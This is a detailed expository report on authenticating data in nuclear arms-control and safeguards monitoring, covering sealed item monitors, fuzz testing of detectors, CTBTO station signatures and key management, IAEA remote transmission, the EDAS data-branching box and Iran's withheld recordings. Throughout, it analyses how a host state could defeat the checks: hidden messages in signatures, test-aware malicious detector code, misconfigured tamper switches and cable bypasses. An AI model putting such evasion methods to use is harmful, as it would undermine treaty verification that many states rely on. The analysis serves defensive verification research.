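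The 32-switch check planned for the next version could detect some alterations before use, but altered firmware could hash a hidden copy of the original. The designers suggest filling the empty memory with pseudorandom numbers to leave no room for the copy. If a short formula generates those numbers, however, altered firmware can store only the formula, recalculate the numbers when it needs them, and use the space for something else. Truly random numbers contributed by both sides would be safer because no program can shorten them. Even then, altered firmware could save a few kilobytes by compressing the original program, and the check would not reveal an extra chip on the circuit board.

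### The demonstration at Y-12

Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States tested some of these ideas in a June 2022 trial at the Y-12 weapons plant. According to Brotz and colleagues, the four countries wanted to find out whether an inspector could bring its own technology into a sensitive facility and meet the host's certification rules, and how those rules would affect the inspector's confidence in the data. One of the three European partners supplied the device, so Y-12 had to handle foreign equipment, as it would under a treaty.

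The device was the wired version of Sandia's item monitor. A loop of optical fibre passes through the seal points on a container, and both ends connect to a small battery-powered unit in a double-walled case. The unit records and signs a message whenever somebody opens or closes the loop. It also records and signs a message about its own condition every four hours, or at another agreed interval. Sandia first built the monitor with a radio, but radio energy close to a warhead raises concerns about nuclear explosive safety. The wired version sends its data only when somebody places a reader over three metal pins in the case.

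Brotz and colleagues designed the unit for a warhead's passage through dismantlement, which they expected to take about two weeks. The two sides initialise the unit together. The host then does all the handling, and seals and unseals the warhead's container about ten times, while the inspectors check the fibre and the case and record the time of each operation. At the end, the inspectors read out the unit's messages and compare them with their notes.

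The seal's design meets the inspector's needs better than the host's. The seal signs with ECDSA, which uses a fresh random number for every signature and so makes a subliminal channel possible. Two weeks of routine messages and ten openings and closings produce about 104 signatures. If the random numbers are 256 bits long, a common size, a rigged seal could hide more than three kilobytes in them. The seal measures little besides its fibre, case, temperature and battery voltage, so it should have nothing secret to send, but the host has to make sure that nobody has added another sensor. The seal can also encrypt its messages, and a host that wants to read them should insist on having this function removed.

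Initialising the device also needs care, because one side's computer has to load the date and time, and the other side has little reason to trust that computer. Brotz and colleagues suggest connecting the computer to the device through an interface that can pass on only correctly formatted settings, and doing this in a room where there is nothing secret to record.

Vavrek and colleagues (2024) list the demonstration among recent efforts but still describe authentication as "an open problem in arms control". The four countries have since moved on to harder cases. The Norwegian radiation safety authority (DSA, 2024) reports an exercise at Sandia in which about 40 people tried out continuous monitoring of a mock weapons plant. Continuous monitoring relies more heavily on devices that work while no inspector is there.

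### Feeding the detector random settings

An inspector who gets a detector back from the host could look for tampering by testing how it behaves, without taking it apart. Programmers have used *fuzz testing* since the 1980s to find faults in software by giving it random inputs and seeing whether it crashes. Vavrek and colleagues adapted the idea to a radiation detector. The inspector measures a known source many times under randomly chosen settings. After the host has had the detector, the inspector repeats the measurements under the same settings, which the host must not know in advance, and compares the results.

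Radioactive decay is random, so repeated measurements differ even when nobody has touched the detector. Each measurement is a spectrum, a count of gamma rays in each of 1,024 energy bins. To compare two spectra, the researchers square the difference between the two counts in each bin, divide by their sum, and average the results over all the bins. Counts of 400 and 440, for example, give 1,600/840, or about 1.9. If the spectra differ only by chance, the average should be about 1.

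Their detector was a sodium iodide crystal connected to a small computer, and they took 100 measurements of a caesium source, each lasting 30 seconds. They simulated a host that removes a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead and hides the loss by making the computer count some gamma rays twice. The malicious code replaced a routine in a widely used software library, so hashing the measurement program would not have revealed it. It was active only between 2 and 3 p.m., when the host expected the real inspection. The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, which varied between 1 and 4 p.m.

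Every comparison stayed below the alarm threshold of 2 without the malicious code, but 38 of the 100 exceeded it when the code was running, which is consistent with a window that covers a third of the possible times. In a second attack, the code added or removed counts whenever the total differed from the expected value. Of 100 comparisons, 70 exceeded the threshold, which the researchers had doubled to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted between runs. One measurement from the untampered detector still stood out, probably because of a start-up effect.

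The first result depends heavily on the clock range, which the researchers chose knowing when the attack would run. An inspector who did not know the hour would have to search at least a week. A one-hour window is 1/168 of a week, so 100 randomly chosen times would all fall outside it with probability (167/168)^100, or 55 percent. About 500 measurements, taking a little over four hours, would reduce this to 5 percent. If the code were active for one hour in a year, the inspector would need about 26,000 measurements, or nine days of continuous testing, to reach the same 5 percent.

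Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a host's malicious code could ignore the clock and wait until the detector recognised weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so tests with caesium would never trigger it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way. To trigger the code, the inspector would have to test with uranium or plutonium, which is harder to arrange. The method also works poorly with an information barrier, because a device that outputs only a few bits leaves the inspector very little to compare.

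The original method also limits the inspector to settings recorded before the host had the detector, because any later baseline could come from a tampered device. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, therefore compared the suspect detector with a "golden copy", a similar detector that never leaves the inspector's laboratory. This would let the inspector use a new random sequence at every visit, so it would not matter if the host had watched the last one.

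They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them dating from 1985 or earlier. Their malicious code ran on Sundays and counted half the gamma rays twice. When they compared a detector with its own earlier results, a fixed threshold separated the Sunday measurements from the rest. Ordinary manufacturing differences between detectors alone produced values of about 3 to 15, so the old thresholds of 2 and 4 were useless. But the values followed a curve when the researchers plotted them against the pulse width setting, and the Sunday measurements were clearly above it.

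The researchers found the Sunday points by eye, knowing which points to look for. The attack was also five times as large as the 10 percent duplication in the earlier study. Because the comparison squares the differences, a 10 percent attack would raise the value by only about a twentieth as much, which could easily be lost among differences between detectors. Li and colleagues leave smaller attacks and automatic detection for future work. They also note that damage or wear may cause an unusual result, so an alarm would justify opening the detector but not accusing the host.

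## Nuclear test monitoring: signed data that every state can read

The International Monitoring System (IMS), which monitors for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is the largest network in which states rely on signed data from each other's territory. In Simmons's early designs, the inspector supplied the seismometer and the host worried about what it might send. In the IMS, the host state owns and runs the station, so it has little to fear from the data, but the other states have to decide how far to trust the host.

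The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. By March 2008, 35 had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A Preparatory Commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is preparing, runs the network for now. The stations already send data, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

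The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories:

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records | When it sends data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Ground motion | Continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Ground motion | When Vienna asks |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Continuously |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air | Continuously |
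| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, xenon gas | Daily |

Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, counted 254 finished stations in April 2011, and more than 300 of the 337 facilities now operate.

Any member state can obtain the raw data. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) explains that the CTBTO collects and analyses data but has no mandate to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Member states make that judgement themselves, through their own national data centres. The data were therefore never meant to be secret from the host state, and the signatures have to convince about 180 governments instead of one inspector.

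### Ten seconds of ground motion

A typical seismic station measures movement in three directions, up and down, north and south, and east and west. A *digitiser* turns the sensor's voltage into numbers. Nanometrics' *NmxToCD11 Version 1.12 User Guide* (2005), a manual from a Canadian manufacturer, explains how its equipment prepares the data in the CTBTO's format for continuous data, called CD-1.1:

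1. The digitiser collects ten seconds of readings from one channel. At 40 readings a second and four bytes each, they take up 1,600 bytes before compression.
2. It puts them into a *channel subframe* together with status information, such as whether the clock has lost its satellite signal and whether somebody has opened the vault.
3. A plug-in card in the digitiser signs the subframe. The private key cannot leave the card, and the signature is 40 bytes long.
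4. A computer at the station combines the subframes from all the channels into one *data frame*. It can sign the whole frame with a second card.
5. The computer sends the frame to Vienna and keeps a record of which frames the data centre has acknowledged.

The channel signature reveals any change made to the data between the digitiser and the station's computer, and the frame signature covers the assembled message. Frames are numbered in sequence. If the connection fails, the station stores its data and later sends the newest frames first, because at least 97 percent of the data should reach Vienna within five minutes.

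Radionuclide stations work more slowly. They draw air through a filter for a day, wait up to another day for short-lived natural radioactivity to decay, and then measure the filter for at least 20 hours. They send the resulting spectrum by e-mail. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* describes a 1999 trial at Sandia in which these messages were signed with S/MIME, a standard that ordinary e-mail software also supports.

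The early stations signed with DSA, partly for political reasons. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* describes an unnamed monitoring organisation whose details closely match the IMS. Several governments did not want the organisation to spread encryption technology around the world. DSA keys can, in principle, only sign, whereas RSA keys can also encrypt.

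However, DSA is one of the schemes in which Simmons found room for hidden messages. If about half of each 40-byte signature can carry hidden data, three channels signing every ten seconds could carry roughly half a megabyte of it a day. The card has little information to hide there, because it receives only a hash to sign (Güralp Systems, *CD1.1 User Manual*, 2010). But a rigged card could leak its own private key, which would let its manufacturer forge the station's data. By 2014, Sandia National Laboratories listed ECDSA with the newer SHA-2 hash functions as the method for continuous data, but ECDSA also leaves room for hidden messages.

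### When a signature fails

In Vienna, software checks each signature against the station's certificate and a list of certificates that the CTBTO has revoked. When a message arrives by e-mail, the software verifies the signature, checks the format and files the message for processing, according to a tender for maintaining the software, CTBTO's *Maintenance and Enhancements for Verification Data and Products Messaging System* (2023). A second program signs data and event bulletins and sends them to authorised users in the member states.

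According to Sandia, the data centre does not use continuous data to detect events if their signature fails verification. Crawford and Chadwick write that the centre's software alerts its operators to the failure, and that national data centres can run the same check and keep their own records of failures. The staff in Vienna therefore could not easily conceal a failure or alter a station's data.

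Under the rule on failed signatures, a host could get its station's data ignored for an hour by damaging the signatures instead of cutting the line. Either would leave a visible gap, but the network has to tolerate some gaps because equipment breaks. Continuous stations must deliver 98 percent of their data, so a station could send nothing for a week each year and still meet the target. A radionuclide station is allowed to be out of action for seven days in a row. A host planning a test could try to arrange a breakdown to coincide with it.

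### Why Sandia recommended public keys

Sandia's 1996 study, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures because any state that holds a shared key can forge data with it. Giving each state its own secret key would stop states from deceiving one another this way. But 182 states had signed the treaty by April 2011, so a station would have had to attach 182 tags to every subframe. At 32 bytes each, the tags would total 5,824 bytes, more than three times the size of the readings. With public-key signatures, every state, including those that join later, can verify the same 40-byte signature.

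Shared keys are more practical where the same organisation controls both ends of the link. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* considers a future on-site inspection in which inspectors send readings from their tablets to their own server. The paper suggests shared keys for most of the data, because the calculation is faster, and digital signatures for critical evidence.

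The 1996 study also compared places to sign the data, and the option of not signing, and recommended signing at every critical station. If a national data centre signed the data instead, nobody could detect changes made between the station and the centre. If only the international data centre in Vienna signed the data, every state would have to trust that centre.

Another Sandia paper from that year, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), modelled the network as a set of points that process information and looked for weaknesses at each. It recommended signing the commands sent to stations as well as the data, protecting the sensors against tampering, and keeping recent data at the station. It also warned that the data centre in Vienna might be a single point of failure, and suggested that national centres back up its archive. Such backups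 work well with signatures made at the station, because a national centre can verify its own copy of the data and produce its own list of events.

The published threat analyses found a more basic problem. The states had not agreed on what they were protecting the network against. *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats and proposed security attributes* (1996) proposed four threats to the system as a whole because the negotiators had not clearly stated any. Later that year, the *Initial CTBT* paper still listed a threat model and a trust model among the unresolved issues. The host's staff can safely look after the keys if the main threat is an outsider who breaks into the communication lines, but not if it is the host.

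Signing also requires someone to make sure that the keys are genuine. *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Craft, Sandia, 1997) set out security and operational requirements for generating and distributing them. Craft's solution used public keys and spread trust among several parties, with methods similar to those that companies were adopting for their own certificates. Sandia then showed in *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) that signing hardware could be added to an old station as well as built into a new one.

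### How a station gets its certificate

Crawford and Chadwick describe how the organisation they studied planned to link each public key to its station:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair.
2. If the team is satisfied with the process, its members send the public key to the key management centre in messages that they sign themselves.
3. Several officials at the centre check the signatures and look for other evidence that the team was really at the station.
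4. If enough officials approve, the *certificate authority*, the body that issues certificates, signs one for the station.
5. The certificate goes into a directory that the data centre can consult.

The overriding rule was that no single person should control any part of the system that others had to trust. For example, if three of seven officials had to approve each certificate, two dishonest officials could not get a false one issued, and it would take five to block a genuine one. The same rule applied to access to important equipment and to backup copies of keys.

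The designers had considered enforcing the rule with *threshold cryptography*, which divides a private key among several people so that a minimum number must cooperate to sign. They gave up the idea because no practical version existed for DSA at the time, and researchers had found flaws in some of the other schemes. Instead, they relied on procedures and on software that counts approvals. This is weaker because the certificate authority's private key still exists in one piece, and anyone who gained control of it could sign without the approvals.

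Some sensors deep underground or on the seabed could not produce a standard certificate request, which includes a signature made with the new private key to prove that the device has it. For these sensors, the people on site had to record the public key and vouch for it.

Keys were to last at least five years. To replace one, the station would generate a new pair when it received a signed command, then sign its request for a new certificate with the old key. It would keep using the old key until the new certificate was ready. The message format attached to the CTBTO's 2023 tender suits this procedure because it has separate commands for generating a key pair and for starting to use it. Crawford and Chadwick also wanted to require more than one person to issue the same command, but the CTBTO had not yet implemented this.

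All this took considerable effort. Crawford and Chadwick found that many users struggled with the idea of public-key cryptography. Those who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the burden, and the others tended to think it was not worth the trouble. The CTBTO still teaches the subject from the beginning. Its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a course held in Vienna and nearby Seibersdorf from 27 to 29 April 2026. (PKI stands for public key infrastructure, the system of keys and certificates.) Member states nominate the participants, who learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on several makes of digitiser.

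### What a signature from the host's own station proves

The operators who generate the keys generally work for the host, so a dishonest host could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, keep a copy of the private key and ask the CTBTO to certify the public key. The request would prove that the host had the private key, but not that the key existed only inside a sealed card. Independent observers could prevent this when the station opens by watching the operators generate the key in the card. If the host's staff later replaced the key without observers, the new certificate would give much less assurance. A card could help by signing each new public key with a second key installed at the factory, but the other states would then have to trust the card's manufacturer.

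A host can get false data signed without a copy of the key by feeding false readings into the digitiser. At a manually operated radionuclide station, the operator who changes the filter every day could measure a clean filter instead of the real one. The signature on the clean filter's spectrum would be valid.

Tamper detection makes this harder. In the Nanometrics equipment, a switch on the vault door might produce 0 volts when the door is closed and 5 volts when it is open. The digitiser multiplies the voltage by a scale factor and reports an open door if the result is above 1. The warning is part of the signed subframe, so nobody can remove it on the way to Vienna without invalidating the signature.

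But the station's staff choose the scale factor on a settings screen. If they set it to 0.1, the 5 volts become 0.5 and the digitiser reports a closed door. They could also disconnect the switch and hold the input at 0 volts. Even when the switch works, its signal is the same for sabotage and repairs. Crawford and Chadwick write that data centre staff would compare alarms with published maintenance plans, so a host could tamper with the station during an announced maintenance visit.

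Inspectors from the CTBTO's technical secretariat can look for such tricks when they certify a station. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (Herrington, Rembold and colleagues) describes the process at the first American station to pass, near Mina in Nevada. Sandia compiled the station's documents, tested its equipment and held a rehearsal before the CTBTO's team came. The CTBTO's required tests included cutting the power, checking the security system, changing the key remotely and recording the data in parallel for comparison. Early stations had trouble with authentication, partly because the CTBTO had not yet given operators and manufacturers detailed specifications. Certification is good evidence that the station worked when the team visited, but the host runs it for years afterwards.

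A valid signature is therefore much stronger evidence against the host than in its favour. If the Nevada station sent a signed record of an explosion on American territory, the United States could hardly accuse the CTBTO of inventing it, because the CTBTO never had the private key. Simmons needed three separate keys to settle such disputes because the inspector in his two-key design could forge the data. The United States could still claim that somebody had stolen the key, but it would have to explain how this happened at a station run by its own contractors. A signed record of a quiet hour shows only that somebody with the station's key or access to its equipment sent it.

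### Comparing stations in different countries

Other states have to look at other stations to decide whether a quiet record is true. The data centre first gets a rough location for an event from the primary stations. It then requests data from every auxiliary station within 30 degrees of that location, or about 3,300 kilometres, and from more distant ones that are likely to have recorded the event. A circle of that radius covers 6.7 percent of the Earth's surface. If the stations were evenly spread, it would contain about three primary and eight auxiliary seismic stations. A large country may own several of these but is unlikely to own them all.

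Coxhead and Jepsen argue that when stations in several countries detect an event, nobody should be able to dispute that it happened. States may still disagree about whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The network detected North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009 without its cooperation.

Earthquakes also help expose false data. The data centre reports around 100 events a day that may need a closer look, and stations in several countries record many of them. A host that replayed an old recording would probably leave out earthquakes that its neighbours recorded, and might include one that they did not. It would be less likely to be caught if it kept the real signal and removed only the explosion, which is easier if it knows the time of the explosion in advance. This could work for a small test that no foreign station recorded clearly.

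Crawford and Chadwick concluded that trust came from the number of stations, measuring methods and countries involved, and that signatures alone did not create it. The organisation had planned all three before it added signatures. States can also use data from outside the treaty's network, including data from the many seismic stations that governments and research institutions run for their own purposes. A host that falsified data from its own station would have no control over stations in other countries.

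## Nuclear safeguards: remote monitoring and copies of operators' instruments

The IAEA checks that states do not divert uranium and plutonium from civil plants to weapons. Its cameras, seals and radiation detectors are installed in reactor halls and fuel stores on the host's territory, as test-ban stations are. Unlike those stations, many of these instruments encrypt the data they send, and the host usually does not receive a readable copy. The host here consists of two parties with different interests, the state and the *operator*, which is the company or agency that runs the plant.

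### From the fuel store to Vienna

The IAEA calls its system *remote data transmission*. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) defines it as the ability to collect data at headquarters or a regional office from unattended instruments in a plant. The data usually pass through four stages:

1. The instrument records an event, such as a picture or the opening of a seal, then signs and encrypts the record.
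2. The instrument or a collection computer at the plant stores it.
3. The IAEA's computers request the data over a network, directly from each camera or sensor where they can. Without a connection, an inspector collects the data on the next visit.
4. The IAEA decrypts the data, checks the signatures and runs software that helps inspectors review them.

Remote transmission saves inspectors a trip to the site and lets them see early when an instrument is deteriorating. The IAEA recently approved it for routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates and relies on it at the central spent fuel store at Chornobyl. In Ukraine, where the war has often kept inspectors away, unattended instruments have helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material.

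The IAEA puts the availability of its cameras, seals and unattended detectors above 99.9 percent. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses. The figure shows that the equipment rarely breaks down, but it does not measure how much data a host could withhold.

The number of connected systems is harder to establish. An undated IAEA leaflet, probably from about 2020, lists 137 remotely monitored facilities, 1,563 surveillance cameras and 24,800 seals. The 137 facilities are about a tenth of the 1,314 facilities and other locations then under safeguards, although many of those locations hold very little nuclear material. The 2025 report lists about 55,600 pieces of equipment in use at headquarters and in 59 states, but this total includes laboratory and office equipment as well as instruments in plants.

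### What the state may see

The main legal text is Article 14 of the model Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement to the standard safeguards agreement. It obliges the state to permit and protect the IAEA's communications with its headquarters, including transmissions from unattended instruments. It also requires these transmissions to take account of the state's need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive design information. But it gives the state no right to read the data before they are sent, and it does not mention cryptographic keys.

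If either the state or the IAEA asks, they set out the details in *subsidiary arrangements*. These are usually confidential, so the rules on access may differ between states without outsiders knowing. By June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force, and 47 had a safeguards agreement without one. The standard agreement entitles every state to hear the results of inspections and the IAEA's conclusions, but this is much less than seeing the data.

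*Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, a Sandia paper by Coram, Hymel and colleagues for a 2014 IAEA symposium, describes a battery-powered seal on a container of nuclear material. The seal's messages pass through the operator's plant and then over the internet. Coram and colleagues treat the operator as an adversary and assume that the operator does not receive the data. This is an account by engineers who build the instruments, not an IAEA rule, and equipment from other suppliers may work differently.

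Sandia changed the handling of the seal's keys over four generations:

| Generation | Key for signing | Key for encryption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Second shared secret, loaded by hand | Copies of both keys exist outside the seal |
| 2 | Private key that the seal makes itself | Shared secret, loaded by hand | The operator might replace the public key on its way to the inspector |
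| 3 | As in generation 2, but the inspector vouches for the public key | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Copies of the encryption key exist outside the seal |
| 4 | As in generation 3 | Temporary key that the seal and the inspector agree over the network | Everything depends on the inspector's first contact with the seal |

The second-generation seal sent its public key over the operator's network when it first connected. A dishonest operator could substitute its own public key, then change and re-sign every later message. The operator would also need the encryption key, but somebody could steal it because it had existed outside the seal.

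The third generation prevents the swap. The inspector first connects the seal to a *signing authority*, a device that only the inspector controls and might keep at headquarters. This device signs the seal's public key, much as the certificate authority does for a test-ban station. The inspector's computer can prove its identity to the seal in the same way, which matters because the seal accepts commands.

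In the fourth generation, the seal and the inspector's computer each contribute half of a new encryption key, then discard the temporary keys that protected the exchange. So someone who records the traffic and extracts the seal's permanent private key years later still cannot read the old messages.

This protection also limits the host's ability to read past traffic. With the earlier generations, the inspector could have loaded a new encryption key after a month and given the host the old one. The host could then have decrypted the traffic it had recorded and checked it for anything improper, much as in Sandia's delayed release of keys in 1972. It could not have forged anything, because the signing key was separate. With the fourth generation, the host can check past traffic only if the inspector keeps a copy of each temporary key.

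### Why the data are not readable

Only some of the reasons for encrypting safeguards data justify keeping the host out. Pictures of a fuel store could help a thief, and data on weights and movements could reveal a plant's output to a competitor. Baldwin notes that operators often require the inspector to keep data confidential. The inspector could meet this requirement by encrypting the data and giving the host a key, which would let the host read everything while keeping out thieves and competitors.

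Baldwin also writes that an inspectorate may not want the operator to know whether an instrument is working, which is the stronger reason to withhold its data. If an operator can see a camera's pictures, it knows which corner of the room is out of view and notices at once when the lens fogs up. It could wait for such a failure before moving a fuel container. This is less of a problem with a seismometer, because a host can estimate the seismometer's sensitivity from its own instruments, and other stations may record the same explosion.

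Even without a key, the operator can see when messages are sent and how long they are. A camera that transmits only when something moves would therefore reveal when it had detected movement. Sending messages of fixed length at fixed times would hide this.

The host cannot check the data for hidden content because it cannot read them. A camera sending a 50-kilobyte picture every ten minutes would produce 7.2 megabytes of unreadable data a day, compared with the half a megabyte that might be hidden in a test-ban station's signatures. The host has to rely on examining the equipment before installation, agreeing where each camera points, and trusting the IAEA to protect what it receives. States have probably accepted this because the data go to an international body with a duty of confidentiality, and would find it harder to accept if the data went to a rival's weapons laboratory.

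The IAEA shares some equipment with national or regional inspectorates such as Euratom, the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate, so a second inspectorate sometimes reads the data. In the year to June 2025, these inspectorates also supplied cameras for joint use and developed software for reviewing data. Two inspectorates can compare what they received from the same camera, but the operator does not see any of it.

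### A copy of the operator's own readings

Sandia and Euratom have tried taking inspection data from the operator's own instruments, because plants already have scales, barcode readers and thermometers and may have no room for a second set. With the *Enhanced Data Authentication System* (EDAS), the operator keeps using its instrument, and a small box on the cable sends the inspector a signed and encrypted copy of all the data that passes along it.

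The collaboration took years to reach a working plant. According to Thomas and Hymel (2016, *AS41*), the first draft of the agreement between the US Department of Energy and Euratom dates from June 2006. Engineers demonstrated the concept in Italy in 2010, and in 2012 the team collected requirements at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory in northern England.

The first prototype was designed mainly around the inspector's needs. *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what each side wanted from the second. The inspector wanted a copy that was accurate, complete, authentic, meaningful and confidential. The copy had to be meaningful because an operator might use a private code, for example by treating "on" as "off". Above all, the operator wanted the box never to drop, delay or change the operator's data, even if the box failed. The inspector also had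 to be unable to send anything to the instrument, and the operator had to be able to unplug the box at any time and reconnect its own cable.

Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, explain how the box meets these demands. It measures 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres. The operator's wires run through it without a break, so the instrument keeps working when the box has no power. A tap on each wire passes the signal across an electrical barrier that works in one direction only. On the other side of the barrier, a small computer does the following:

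1. It collects the copied data until it has a set number of bytes or a set time has passed.
2. It adds the time, and signs the resulting packet with a private key that it generated itself.
3. It encrypts the packet and sends it to the inspector's computer.
4. It also sends regular signed heartbeats.

Software on the inspector's side has to use information from the operator to identify which bytes are a weight and which are a barcode, because the box does not interpret the data.

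The two sets of requirements still conflicted over error correction. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues explain in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the box and the instrument have separate clocks, so the box might occasionally misread a bit. A single wrong bit can turn a P in a barcode into a Q. Many computer connections correct such errors by asking the sender to repeat the message, but the box must not send anything to the operator's instrument. The box signs the data after reading it, so its signature would be valid even on the wrong letter. This error never occurred in months of tests.

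### The Springfields trial

The trial ran from March to November 2015 at a gate through which cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, enter and leave the factory. One box copied data from the barcode scanner that identified each cylinder, and another copied data from the scale. Both sent their packets to an on-site Euratom computer. The team could visit only during Euratom's inspections, which took a few days each month.

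*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings over nine months, and that all of them matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

There were no errors in 1,361 events, so the true error rate is probably below about one in 450. This is good evidence that the boxes copied accurately, but the trial did not test whether anybody could deceive them. The team compared the copies with the operator's own records, so false data on the cable would have appeared in both.

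The second box's position made this a practical concern. The scale sent its measurements continuously to a weighing terminal, and the box was connected to the terminal's output, at a point the team had agreed with the operator. The box therefore received a weight only when the factory's system requested one from the terminal. If somebody had adjusted the terminal to subtract 100 kilograms, the box would have signed the wrong weight. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) therefore presents EDAS as a complement to independent safeguards instruments, not a replacement.

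The trial also exposed weaknesses that matter more against a dishonest operator, which Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, list:

- The box's clock reset whenever it lost power.
- The box could not tell whether somebody had unplugged the operator's cable, or whether data were travelling on wires that it did not monitor.
- The cryptography needed improvement.
- The box had no tamper-indicating case to protect its keys.

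The undetected cable is the most serious of these, because the operator had insisted on being able to bypass the box. An operator could reconnect its own cable, bring in an undeclared cylinder, and plug the box back in. The heartbeats would continue, and the inspector would see what looked like a period of no activity. The prototype also sent its public key to the inspector's computer when it connected, much like the second-generation seal, so a substitute box might have been able to connect using its own key.

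Sandia addressed these points in a third version. It reports a disconnected cable and any activity on the unused wires, and its clock drifts by no more than about two and a half minutes a year. Its key exchange resists an attacker on the line, and it destroys its key in about 50 millionths of a second if it detects tampering. The parts cost roughly $370 per box for a batch of ten. A bypass would still interrupt the data, but the inspector would know and could ask why.

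In November 2016 Sandia filed a provisional patent, and by December it was talking to companies that might sell the system. The US Department of Energy's catalogue lists version 2.0 of the software from March 2017. Thomas suggested further uses, such as watching the configuration port of an IAEA instrument for unauthorised changes, or letting two inspectorates share one instrument. In its research plan for 2012 to 2023, the IAEA gave high urgency to secure ways of using operators' instruments.

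### An operator that knows what went in

The operator at Springfields could read its own scale but not the encrypted packets that left the box. An operator worried only about interference with the plant would gain nothing from reading the packets, because it can test the one-way barrier, watch its own system and unplug the box.

Seeing the original readings helps a good deal if an operator is worried about what the inspector learns, because a box that works as described can reveal nothing else. But the readings can reveal more together than separately. Suppose a cylinder arrives weighing 14,800 kilograms and its barcode shows that it leaves eleven days later weighing 2,400. The inspector can infer that the factory removed 12,400 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. After several months, the inspector could estimate how much the factory processes, how long it keeps each cylinder and how many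 cylinders it holds. Thomas and colleagues recognised before the trial that an operator might consider some of this sensitive. An operator can judge this risk from its own records without decrypting any packets.

Seeing the readings gives the operator little protection against a rigged box. The operator can check that an encrypted packet has the expected length, but cannot confirm that it contains only the reading, the time and the agreed labels, because a rigged box could replace part of that content with other data. The box also runs a full Linux operating system on a general-purpose processor, so examining it would take much longer than examining something like the Hash Box.

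This problem is easier to solve for EDAS than for IAEA cameras. The encryption is meant to exclude third parties, and the operator already has the data. The inspector could therefore let the operator decrypt the packets, or send them unencrypted to a computer on the site that checks them and then encrypts them before they leave. Neither option would reveal any new measurements to the operator. The operator might learn about the condition of the box from its status messages, but the inspector could limit those.

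If the packets were readable, the operator could check almost every bit. Unlike a foreign seismometer's readings, an EDAS packet should be an exact copy of data the operator already holds, so any difference would show that something was wrong. That would leave only the time, which the operator can compare with its own clock, and the signature to check.

The signatures could still carry hidden data, because the boxes use ECDSA, whose random numbers can encode it. At about 35 bytes per signature, the 1,361 events at Springfields could have carried about 48 kilobytes in nine months. A signed heartbeat every minute could carry slightly more than that in a day. A unique signature scheme, which allows only one valid signature per message, would close this channel. The arrangement's drawback for the inspector is that it relies on an instrument that the operator owns and could adjust.

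### Iran and the recordings it kept

Both arrangements depend on the host state releasing the data, and Iran's conduct since 2021 shows what happens when a host does not. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for *centrifuges*, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law to end the extra monitoring unless other countries lifted their sanctions.

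On 21 February 2021, two days before Iran was due to stop this monitoring, the IAEA and Iran agreed that the equipment would run for another three months but Iran would keep the recordings. Iranian officials said they would hand over the recordings if sanctions ended and erase them if not. The two sides extended the agreement by a month, and it expired on 24 June. On 12 September they agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and insert new storage media, and that the full media would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides.

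This resembled host review, except that the review had no deadline and the release depended on a political concession from other governments. Local storage also proved vulnerable. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran showed inspectors the cameras it had removed from the site. One had been destroyed, and its storage medium was missing.

In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA never received the earlier recordings. It later reported that it had lost *continuity of knowledge* about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and concluded that it could not restore it. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that lets an inspector account for items without counting them all again. Inspectors still visited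 the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they could not say how many centrifuges Iran had made or where they all were.

Signatures and running numbers would have helped inspectors check the recordings if Iran had released them. But they give the host no reason to hand recordings over, and they cannot replace the footage missed after a camera is removed. Sending a hash of the recordings to Vienna every hour would have let inspectors detect later changes, but they would still have needed the recordings themselves to count centrifuges.

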